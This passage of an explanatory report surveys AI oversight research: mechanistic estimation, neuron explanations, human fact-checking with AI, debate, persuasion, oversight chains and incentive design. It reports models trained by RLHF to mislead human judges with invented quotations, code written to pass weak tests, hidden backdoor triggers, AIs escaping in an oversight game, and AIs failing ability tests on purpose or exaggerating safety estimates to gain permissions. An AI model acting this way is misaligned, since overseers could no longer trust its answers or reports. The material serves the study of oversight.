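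The best results so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its program starts with a description of the inputs' averages, spread and correlations, and works out how each layer changes it without running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general approach, which alternates exact steps with steps that simplify the description before it gets too big.

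For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the program outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions started to do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed depth their method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers a different type of neuron from the one in their main experiments.

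The advantage was larger for rare events. With enough computing power for about 5,700 samples, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. With similar computing power, the program's typical error was under 30 per cent for events about 100 times rarer. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the program often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make it fast.

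The same post compares the result to the first step in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random, and expects the next step, handling what training does to it, to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows how hard, using tiny trained networks that find the second-largest number in a list:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC has got |
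|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation, roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, no competitive estimate |

In the largest of these, the researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. Most of the others have too many connections to separate in the same way, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC would consider even matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger.

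*Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes experiments on small trained transformers. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs but lost to more sophisticated black-box methods. ARC has since gone back to simpler networks. It has also started a contest with AIcrowd in which outsiders estimate a network's outputs from its weights.

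### Explanations that people can read

Other researchers want explanations in ordinary language, which they can already produce for parts of much larger models. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, trained a model to describe what makes a particular neuron fire. Another model reads the description and predicts when the neuron will fire, and the description is scored by how closely the prediction matches what the neuron does. The describing model is based on one with 8 billion parameters, and it outperformed GPT-4, a general-purpose model that is probably much larger.

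Transluce hopes to build assistants that can answer questions about a model's behaviour, internals and training data. It would judge an assistant by whether people who had used it could correctly answer probing questions about the model. This is almost the opposite of ARC's approach, in which people may learn nothing about how the model works.

Scoring descriptions by their predictions is better than asking a judge which ones sound right, but the model that writes the descriptions can still game the score by wording them to suit the model that makes the predictions. The researchers think this is probably happening to some extent. They compared the descriptions with human-written ones and spot-checked them by hand, and the higher-scoring ones did seem better.

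An explanation can also score highly and still miss an important exception. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 passages out of a million, and 999 of those 1,000 are about dogs while the other contains a secret password. The description "fires on text about dogs" gives the right prediction for all but one of the million passages. If the password makes the model do something dangerous, that is the passage people most need to know about. The explanation is easy to read, but it can still badly mislead people about what the model might do.

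### Watching the training

An explanation that only a machine reads could miss the password too, especially if someone has hidden it. Theoretical results in cryptography suggest that someone could plant a behaviour in a network that no efficient analysis of the finished weights would find. To deal with this, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computing power to produce as the model itself, which would roughly double the computing power needed for training.

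The program that uses the explanation doesn't check whether it is true. ARC is comfortable with this, partly because some facts about training leave no evidence that a program could check with little computation. For example, someone may have tried a huge number of random networks and kept one whose average output is high by chance. A program running during the search can record what happened, but it can't give a short proof of it afterwards.

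ARC wants its estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness in training. This is weaker than soundness, which has to hold whatever the prover does. The weaker standard is reasonable for a developer who watches the training herself. A customer who receives only the finished model and its explanation has to trust the developer, whereas someone who receives a Lean proof can run the checker.

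Developers would also need to know what inputs the model will get in use. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can reveal how many people will ask it for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that developers can safely learn this from samples because nothing has shaped the outside world to fool them, whereas gradient descent may have shaped the model to do so. Sampling seems less safe if some users are looking for inputs that make the model misbehave. The same account acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data and doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

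In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to run ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

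## When do people catch an AI's wrong answers?

ARC's explanations are for programs to use, but most explanations that AI systems give are for people. Many experiments have tested whether people make better decisions after reading them, with seemingly contradictory results. To explain these results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer, and that how faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters.

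### A route through a maze

In one example, someone has to decide whether a maze has a way through, and an AI says that it does. If the AI tells her only that, she can either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose that 100 mazes all have a way through. The AI draws a good route for 60 of them, and she can solve 80 per cent of mazes on her own. She accepts the 60 good routes and solves 80 per cent of the other 40, so the number she gets right is

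60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92

A person and an AI can solve mazes better together than either could alone if the person checks the AI's routes. Researchers call this complementary performance. Checking works less well if some mazes have no way through, because a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other route works.

Few explanations let people check an AI's answer. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend typically shows which facts about him counted most. A judge can see that his age counted for a lot and still have no way to check the prediction.

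Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies, on tasks from predicting share prices to treating sepsis. Only five involved explanations that let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Five results are not many, and Fok and Weld could already see the outcomes when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

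### Convincing wrong answers

Cases where the AI is wrong are a good test of the rule. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons. Five groups of 16 people got different kinds of help, including Wikipedia passages and a paragraph from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) with a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it. ChatGPT judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly.

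ChatGPT's explanations raised people's average accuracy from 59 to 74 per cent. The Wikipedia passages raised it to 73 per cent, but people needed two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. The table separates the claims that ChatGPT's one-sided explanation got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
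| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT gave people a wrong explanation, they did worse than chance. Showing them arguments for both sides solved that problem, but they then lost much of the benefit of ChatGPT's explanations when it was right. People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, so people would lose their most useful clue.

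Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and then train the first model to score well by the second model's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers from before and after such training. Participants saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

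The training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted 65 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. When the training used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the figure rose from 47 to 70 per cent. Although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, the trained model invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

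Both experiments used models that were weak by 2026 standards, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it happens with newer models.

### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a stronger fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict and a confidence level. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while crowdworkers on their own averaged 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored only 60.5 per cent and a majority vote of the crowdworkers scored 71.3 per cent, so it made sense to give people only those sentences.

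The researchers then tested what else to show people. One group worked without help, and nine others, with about 70 people in each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only the search results with the selected quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, raising it from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. The people who saw these never saw the AI's verdict. The quotations improved their accuracy when that verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

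People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85 per cent when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and overall they gained nothing. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor harmed them, and the researchers think the group may have ignored both.

Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when people, helped by the quotations, voted on the uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest. This supports Fok and Weld's rule, because people can check a sentence against a quotation but not against a verdict.

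In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations more. However, information that people find useful doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

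Confident wording is another problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes trivia tests with 45 bilingual people for each language, and measures the danger as

risk = (how often people rely on confident answers) × (share of confident answers that are wrong)

If 15 per cent of an AI's confident answers are wrong and people rely on 60 per cent of its confident answers, the risk that a confident answer is wrong and someone relies on it is 9 per cent. This holds if people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, which is a fair assumption if they can't tell them apart.

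### Critics and clearer solutions

An AI can also look for faults in an answer instead of defending it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave people model-written criticisms of summaries, and they found about 50 per cent more flaws than people without the criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in programs. It found more bugs than human reviewers, but it also reported some that weren't there. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did, though Jain and colleagues note that the person and the AI together could not exceed what the AI achieved alone.

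A criticism can be wrong, but it usually gives people something to check. If a critic says that a program crashes when a list is empty, anyone can run the program with an empty list. Bob has the same advantage in a debate when he names a single clause of the contract.

Developers can also train the AI to write solutions that are easier to follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school maths problems, after finding that training a model only to get the right answer could make its working harder to check. They trained a small model to judge solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones that it would also accept.

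As training went on, people in a hurry got better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's. The researchers knew which model had written each solution, but a person given a clear, tidy solution does not. Training also depended on knowing the right answers, which is easy for school maths but impossible for the vault.

People can also divide the work of checking. In 2020 Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review. Participants caught some of the bad arguments this way, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid.

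Errors in judging single steps add up over an argument, as they did for the conference organiser, so this much disagreement could lead people to reject many sound arguments. The proofs about debate assume that people can judge a single step well, but people in this experiment often couldn't.

### One adviser or two?

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In early experiments on debate, published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text.

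Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people. The debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see and show her short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after talking to one adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who heard no arguments.

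Much of the benefit probably came from the quotations. The software marked a quotation as genuine if it appeared in the text, so the judge had some facts that neither debater could fake. In a 2024 study with AI judges, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat consultancy on a wide range of tasks. But when the judges could already see everything the debaters could, they didn't consistently do better after hearing a debate than when answering alone.

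### Debate without a source text

When a person judges a much more capable AI, there may be no text for the AI to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate under these conditions with 507 people. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

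Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Next, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite statements. Each copy took three turns of up to 100 words per turn. Another 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Everyone then chose between the two statements again.

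| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The single adviser changed more minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it left people much more confident. Debate changed fewer minds, and 19 of the 23 changes were improvements. An improvement this large would be unlikely by chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.028).

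It is less clear how much better debate is than a single adviser. The debate group started almost 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final gap of about 9 points could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Most of the improvement came from people whose general belief about the topic was wrong. Of these 45 people, 9 chose the right statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards, so more than half were still wrong. A separate group of 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but it was not significantly better than guessing.

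Combining several people's answers helped more. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, without having them meet, and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, or from 46 to 65 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. When people met online to discuss a debate they had read, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63 per cent to 62.

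People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right. Keeping only the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent, but left only 28 per cent of the answers. This is some help to a developer who can discard doubtful cases. Without discarding any answers, though, people are wrong about four times in ten, which is far from a guarantee for the vault's owner.

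#### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI models instead. Carro and colleagues showed the debates to several models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and it did no better with a single adviser. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 47.5 per cent.

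The paper's title makes AI judges sound worse than they were. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debate and people became more accurate, but Claude was still right more often. It had probably learned many of the facts in training, so it had little to learn from the debate. The researchers also told the models to start from a true or false belief about each topic, to make them more like the human judges. Before debate, most of these models were right just over 50 per cent of the time. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60 per cent and GPT-4o to 61 per cent, but hardly changed that of the others.

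AI judges also sometimes changed their answers when other judges disagreed. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer abandoned it 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they changed the judge's size and instructions, the judge's scores barely changed with debate but varied with a single adviser, whose errors only the judge could catch. They call this consistent with their idea, but it was not a strong test because the critic and the judge were versions of the same model.

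### Persuasion

A single adviser may become more dangerous as AI gets more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

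The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People barely noticed the difference, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had "lied or made things up".

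This is worrying for anyone who has to judge an AI by reading what it writes, but the participants weren't trying to check its claims, and nobody asked them to look for errors or gave them the other side's case. Whether a policy is good also has no correct answer, so someone who changes her mind after hearing dozens of new claims hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

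In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the side arguing for the truth. People who heard the false case even trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction undid the effect, which is a reason to let a second AI reply before anyone decides.

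### What a checker needs

In the clearest successes, people could check the answer against something the AI couldn't alter, such as the walls of a maze or a genuine quotation. For a program, this could be a test the AI can't predict. Wen and colleagues also asked ten students with programming experience to judge programs, giving them ten minutes for each and letting them run any tests they liked. People in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem.

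After this training, the students accepted 48 per cent of the wrong programs, up from 30 per cent. The programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the students' tests but only 27 per cent of the problem's full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58 per cent of the full set.

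Extra time helps only if people can use it to check the answer. The readers in the same study had three minutes with a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could hardly have checked a quotation in context. But the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. Si and colleagues set no time limit and found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were.

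Expertise changes which kind of help works. By the time Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, its members had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. People now did significantly worse when shown the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence than they did with no help. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the help as people improve, using questions with known answers.

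People's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they catch an AI adviser's errors, because it also depends on how the adviser's side is chosen. Suppose people believe everything the adviser says. If a coin toss decides which of two answers it argues for, they are right 50 per cent of the time. If it chooses its own side and is right 95 per cent of the time, they are right 95 per cent of the time too, but they catch none of its errors in either case. Kenton and colleagues also let the AIs choose which answer to defend, and their AI judges accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

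Even the encouraging results for debate don't establish soundness. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements themselves and told the AI which one to defend, so their results describe an average case, as they acknowledge. An AI that could choose its own false claim might pick one that people find much harder to reject.

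## Can judgement be handed to more capable delegates?

An AI might find false claims that people can't reject but another AI could. People could delegate the judgement to that other AI if they had reason to trust it. One proposal starts with an AI that people already trust. It checks a somewhat stronger AI, which then checks an even stronger one. Another proposal leaves the hardest questions to people's own wiser successors.

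### AIs overseeing stronger AIs

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed an early version called recursive reward modelling. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models learn to predict human preferences and then give feedback to other models, so each generation helps train a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how often such a chain would work.

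The study had language models play four games in which an attacker tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. It rated each model in both roles with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11. It then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena scores. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain succeeds when its strongest AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

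| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that an AI has hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

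The figure for debate looks best partly because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, smarter attackers won more often because more of their faults worked. They were no better at hiding the faults that did work.

Engels and colleagues measured single games, fitted lines to the results and used them to calculate how whole chains would perform, without running one. They told the models to deceive, and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for current systems, though the method could be reused with newer ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead combines rules that make an agent act cautiously with statistical calibration, to get a formal guarantee while the agent is working.

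### How many links?

A longer chain has smaller gaps between its links, but it also has more links that can fail. If the attacker's rating in a game is d points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

and a chain of n equally hard games succeeds with probability pⁿ.

Suppose the strongest AI is 800 points more able than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point lead in the game over an equally able attacker. With n equal links, each attacker is 800/n points more able than its overseer, so its lead in the game is d = 800/n − 400.

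| Links | Attacker's lead, d | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | −320 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | −360 | 89% | 9% |

The chain works best with four links here, but it still fails two times out of three. If the game gave overseers no advantage, a single link would work best and would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. So a chain helps most when catching an attack is easier than carrying one out, and it can't compensate when the task favours the attacker.

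A chain of very reliable links can still have a large risk of failing. If ten links each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the probability that they all work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. For the whole chain to work 95 per cent of the time, each link would have to work about 99.5 per cent of the time. Developers may also need a new chain for each generation of AI. If they needed one every year, and each had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a way that nobody could undo, the chance of avoiding such a failure would fall below half within 14 years.

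#### Mistakes that coincide

An obvious remedy is to put two overseers at each link and stop if either objects. If each misses 5 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. Ten such links would all work about 97.5 per cent of the time.

But two models trained on the same texts, or on the same people's ratings, may miss the same attacks. If they always do, the second overseer adds nothing and the chain is back at 60 per cent. If they share only a fifth of their mistakes, the figure is about 89 per cent. Each overseer in a chain also helps to train or approve the next, so its blind spots can be passed on. The reviewers of the Bun port showed that copies of one model can still catch each other's errors, but an attacker would look for the errors they share.

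A failed link also does more damage than the multiplication accounts for. If an overseer approves an AI it should have rejected, that AI becomes the next overseer, and its approval of later models gives little assurance. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on one another in ways that make errors worse or better.

### A chain of future selves

The other kind of chain runs through people. The SmartVault's owner can tell whether she was fed and safe yesterday, but she may not be able to judge a plan whose effects last for centuries. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to choose such a plan using only true answers to narrow questions. They call it indirect normativity, because the AI's goal is whatever a certain process of reflection would endorse, and nobody has to write down what is good. It would work roughly like this:

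1. The AI considers many possible futures and the people in them, such as the owner tomorrow if it locks the door tonight, and the owner tomorrow if it doesn't.
2. The owner asks what would happen to each of these people over the next 24 hours, and chooses the one she would most trust to decide for her. If one version of her misses a meal and the other doesn't, she will probably choose the one who ate.
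3. That person chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

The AI predicts what each person would choose, so nobody has to wait for this to happen. The owner will usually choose a version of herself from the near future, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. Each person has to judge only a small change, and the last person may understand things that the owner can't.

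No AI could predict in detail what someone at the far end of the chain would think, but Christiano and his co-authors reply that it only has to realise that future people would be unhappy to find themselves dead or powerless. An AI working against people would have to plan for its own successors in much the same way. The proposal also relies on the assumptions about safety and competition that Christiano calls strategy stealing, and on both the AI and the people being able to do fairly basic reasoning about their situation.

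#### Going off course

Small mistakes could add up along this chain too. The proposal acknowledges this and says it isn't clear that the process leads anywhere good. It adds that ordinary life has the same problem, since everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow and hopes to end up wiser.

This reply is fair but incomplete. If a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making an irreversible mistake, they would have only about a one in three chance of avoiding one for 30 years. People do better than that partly because they can undo most mistakes. A later delegate can also reconsider what an earlier one believed, whereas an AI overseer that has gone wrong has a reason to hide it. But a predicted delegate can only correct mistakes that the AI predicts she would notice, and the AI acts on its prediction before anyone has lived through those years.

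The AI might also find it easier to change what its judges want than to give them what they want now. For example, it could let the diamond be stolen and make the owner delighted with an empty vault. Christiano and colleagues would prevent this by having people from one possible future judge another. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the owner, because a different version of her would judge the result. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several serious complications, including that the two versions may want different things, but think the basic idea can probably work.

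### Ten seconds of advertising

The problem is harder if something changes the owner's values in a way she has no concepts for. In the report's example, someone watches a 10-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she decides paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. If she looked back over those five years, she wouldn't see anything wrong.

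True answers to narrow questions don't protect her. She doesn't know how the ad affected her, so the AI can treat her change of mind as chance. The ad doesn't have to contain anything false, just as Alice said nothing false about the bridge in the example from Holland and colleagues.

Christiano and his co-authors address the manipulation without trying to detect it. They use the fact that it is rare unless someone has chosen their actions very carefully. Before watching any ad, the owner would have been indifferent between this one and many others, so the AI should average how the versions of her who saw different ads would rate a world full of paperclips. If there are 1,000 possible ads, and 999 versions of her give that world 1 out of 10 while one gives it 10, the average is 1.009. The AI then has no reason to bring about that world and has a reason to stop her from seeing the ad.

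To calculate that average, the AI has to know what she would have thought if she had seen a different ad. This counterfactual question is fairly easy to answer when the AI chooses the ad, because it already compares the results of many possible actions. It is much harder when the marketer chooses. He picked this ad because it works, so the AI has to imagine him picking one he had no reason to pick, and it may not even know which ads he considered. The authors hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict the effects of his search will also let it predict the alternatives, but they say this is far from certain.

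#### Changing the air

Averaging can also give the wrong result, as in the example of the slightly altered air that slowly drives people mad. Suppose the AI considers 100 mixtures of gases, and only ordinary air keeps the owner sane. The 99 mad versions of her rate a crazy project 9 out of 10, and the sane version rates it 1. The average is 8.9, so the AI concludes that the project is a good idea and that the sane version is the outlier.

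Counting opinions alone can't distinguish the ad from the air, because in both cases one unusual cause leads to one unusual conclusion. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a starting point that other arguments can override, such as the argument that one situation is most like those in which people have always lived. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would have happened if nobody had intervened, because that might include the marketer's ad.

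This rule helps with the air, but it is less useful when someone changes her mind for a good reason. Suppose one book in a thousand contains a sound argument that the owner has never heard. Only the version of her who read that book would be convinced, and the average would treat her as it treats the woman who saw the ad. Comparing conditions doesn't single her out, because reading a book is equally ordinary in all thousand cases. The owner could decide beforehand to trust the version of herself who has read that book, but then she would have to know which book it was. The paper calls averaging a best guess and says that finding out whether it can work will take much more research.

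### Getting a delegate to tell the truth

All of this assumes that the AI answers honestly. Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. A common remedy is to pay the agent in a way that rewards honesty.

Suppose an AI states the probability that its plan is safe, and later loses points according to

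penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the plan was safe and 0 if it wasn't. If the AI's own estimate is 80 per cent, it does best by saying so, with an average penalty of 0.16. Saying 90 per cent would raise the average to 0.17. But suppose the owner lets the AI act only if it states at least 90 per cent. Exaggerating costs it just 0.01 points, so it will exaggerate if being allowed to act is worth more to it than that. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines when conflicting incentives like these make truthful reporting break down.

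In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what rewards and permissions to give an AI when nobody knows its preferences or abilities. They assume that an AI can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but can't pass a test that is too hard for it.

In an example that fits the paper's model, an AI orders supplies for a factory. The factory needs between £0 and £1 million worth, with every amount equally likely, and only the AI knows how much. Model A can handle orders of up to £800,000 and is biased towards overspending by £100,000. Model B can handle any order and is biased towards overspending by £400,000. If large errors count much more than small ones, as they do in the paper, the best spending limits are £800,000 for A and £600,000 for B. But B can fail the harder tests on purpose, be mistaken for A and get the higher limit. If the factory's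 owner is equally likely to have either model, her best option is a single limit of about £710,000 for both, and testing them gains her nothing.

Now suppose B overspends by £100,000 and A by £400,000. The best limits are then £900,000 for B and £600,000 for A. B has no reason to fail the tests, and A can't pass them, so the owner does as well as if she had known which model she had. Tests of ability are therefore a good basis for permissions if stronger models are also better aligned, but they may be useless for this if stronger models are worse aligned, which is the more worrying case.

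#### Scoring one AI against another

If nobody ever finds out whether the plan was safe, the owner can't score reports against the outcome, but may still be able to compare two AIs with each other. In a story based on another of the paper's examples, two AIs each inspect half of a plan, and both would like it to go ahead. Half of all plans are safe, and for these both AIs see a green light. If a plan is unsafe, one AI sees a red light and the other sees a green one. The owner scores each report by how well it predicts the other AI's report.

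| | Other AI reports green | Other AI reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Score for reporting red | 1 | −1 |

If an AI sees red, the other must have seen green. If the other is honest, the first AI scores 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. If an AI sees green, there is a 2/3 chance that the other has too, so the first AI averages 5/9 by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying. The owner also deducts whatever each AI gains from the plan going ahead. Each AI then does best by being honest, provided that the other is honest.

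Other arrangements are also stable. If one AI always reports red and the other always green, neither can raise its score by changing, and the owner rejects every plan, including the safe ones. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such alternatives to later work. The owner also has to know how often the lights match and how much each AI wants the plan to go ahead, which she wouldn't know in the vault. Bergemann and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2026) had an expert model supply the probabilities instead, and that scores of this kind recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when trained to deceive.

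#### A biased overseer

Incentives also matter for the overseers in a chain. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, a weak AI monitors a strong one, which has to choose a number between 0 and 1 that matches the right answer. The strong AI aims too high. The monitor can see by how much, but doesn't know the right answer, and may also prefer a number that is too high. The table shows how the average squared error in the result depends on how much power the monitor has.

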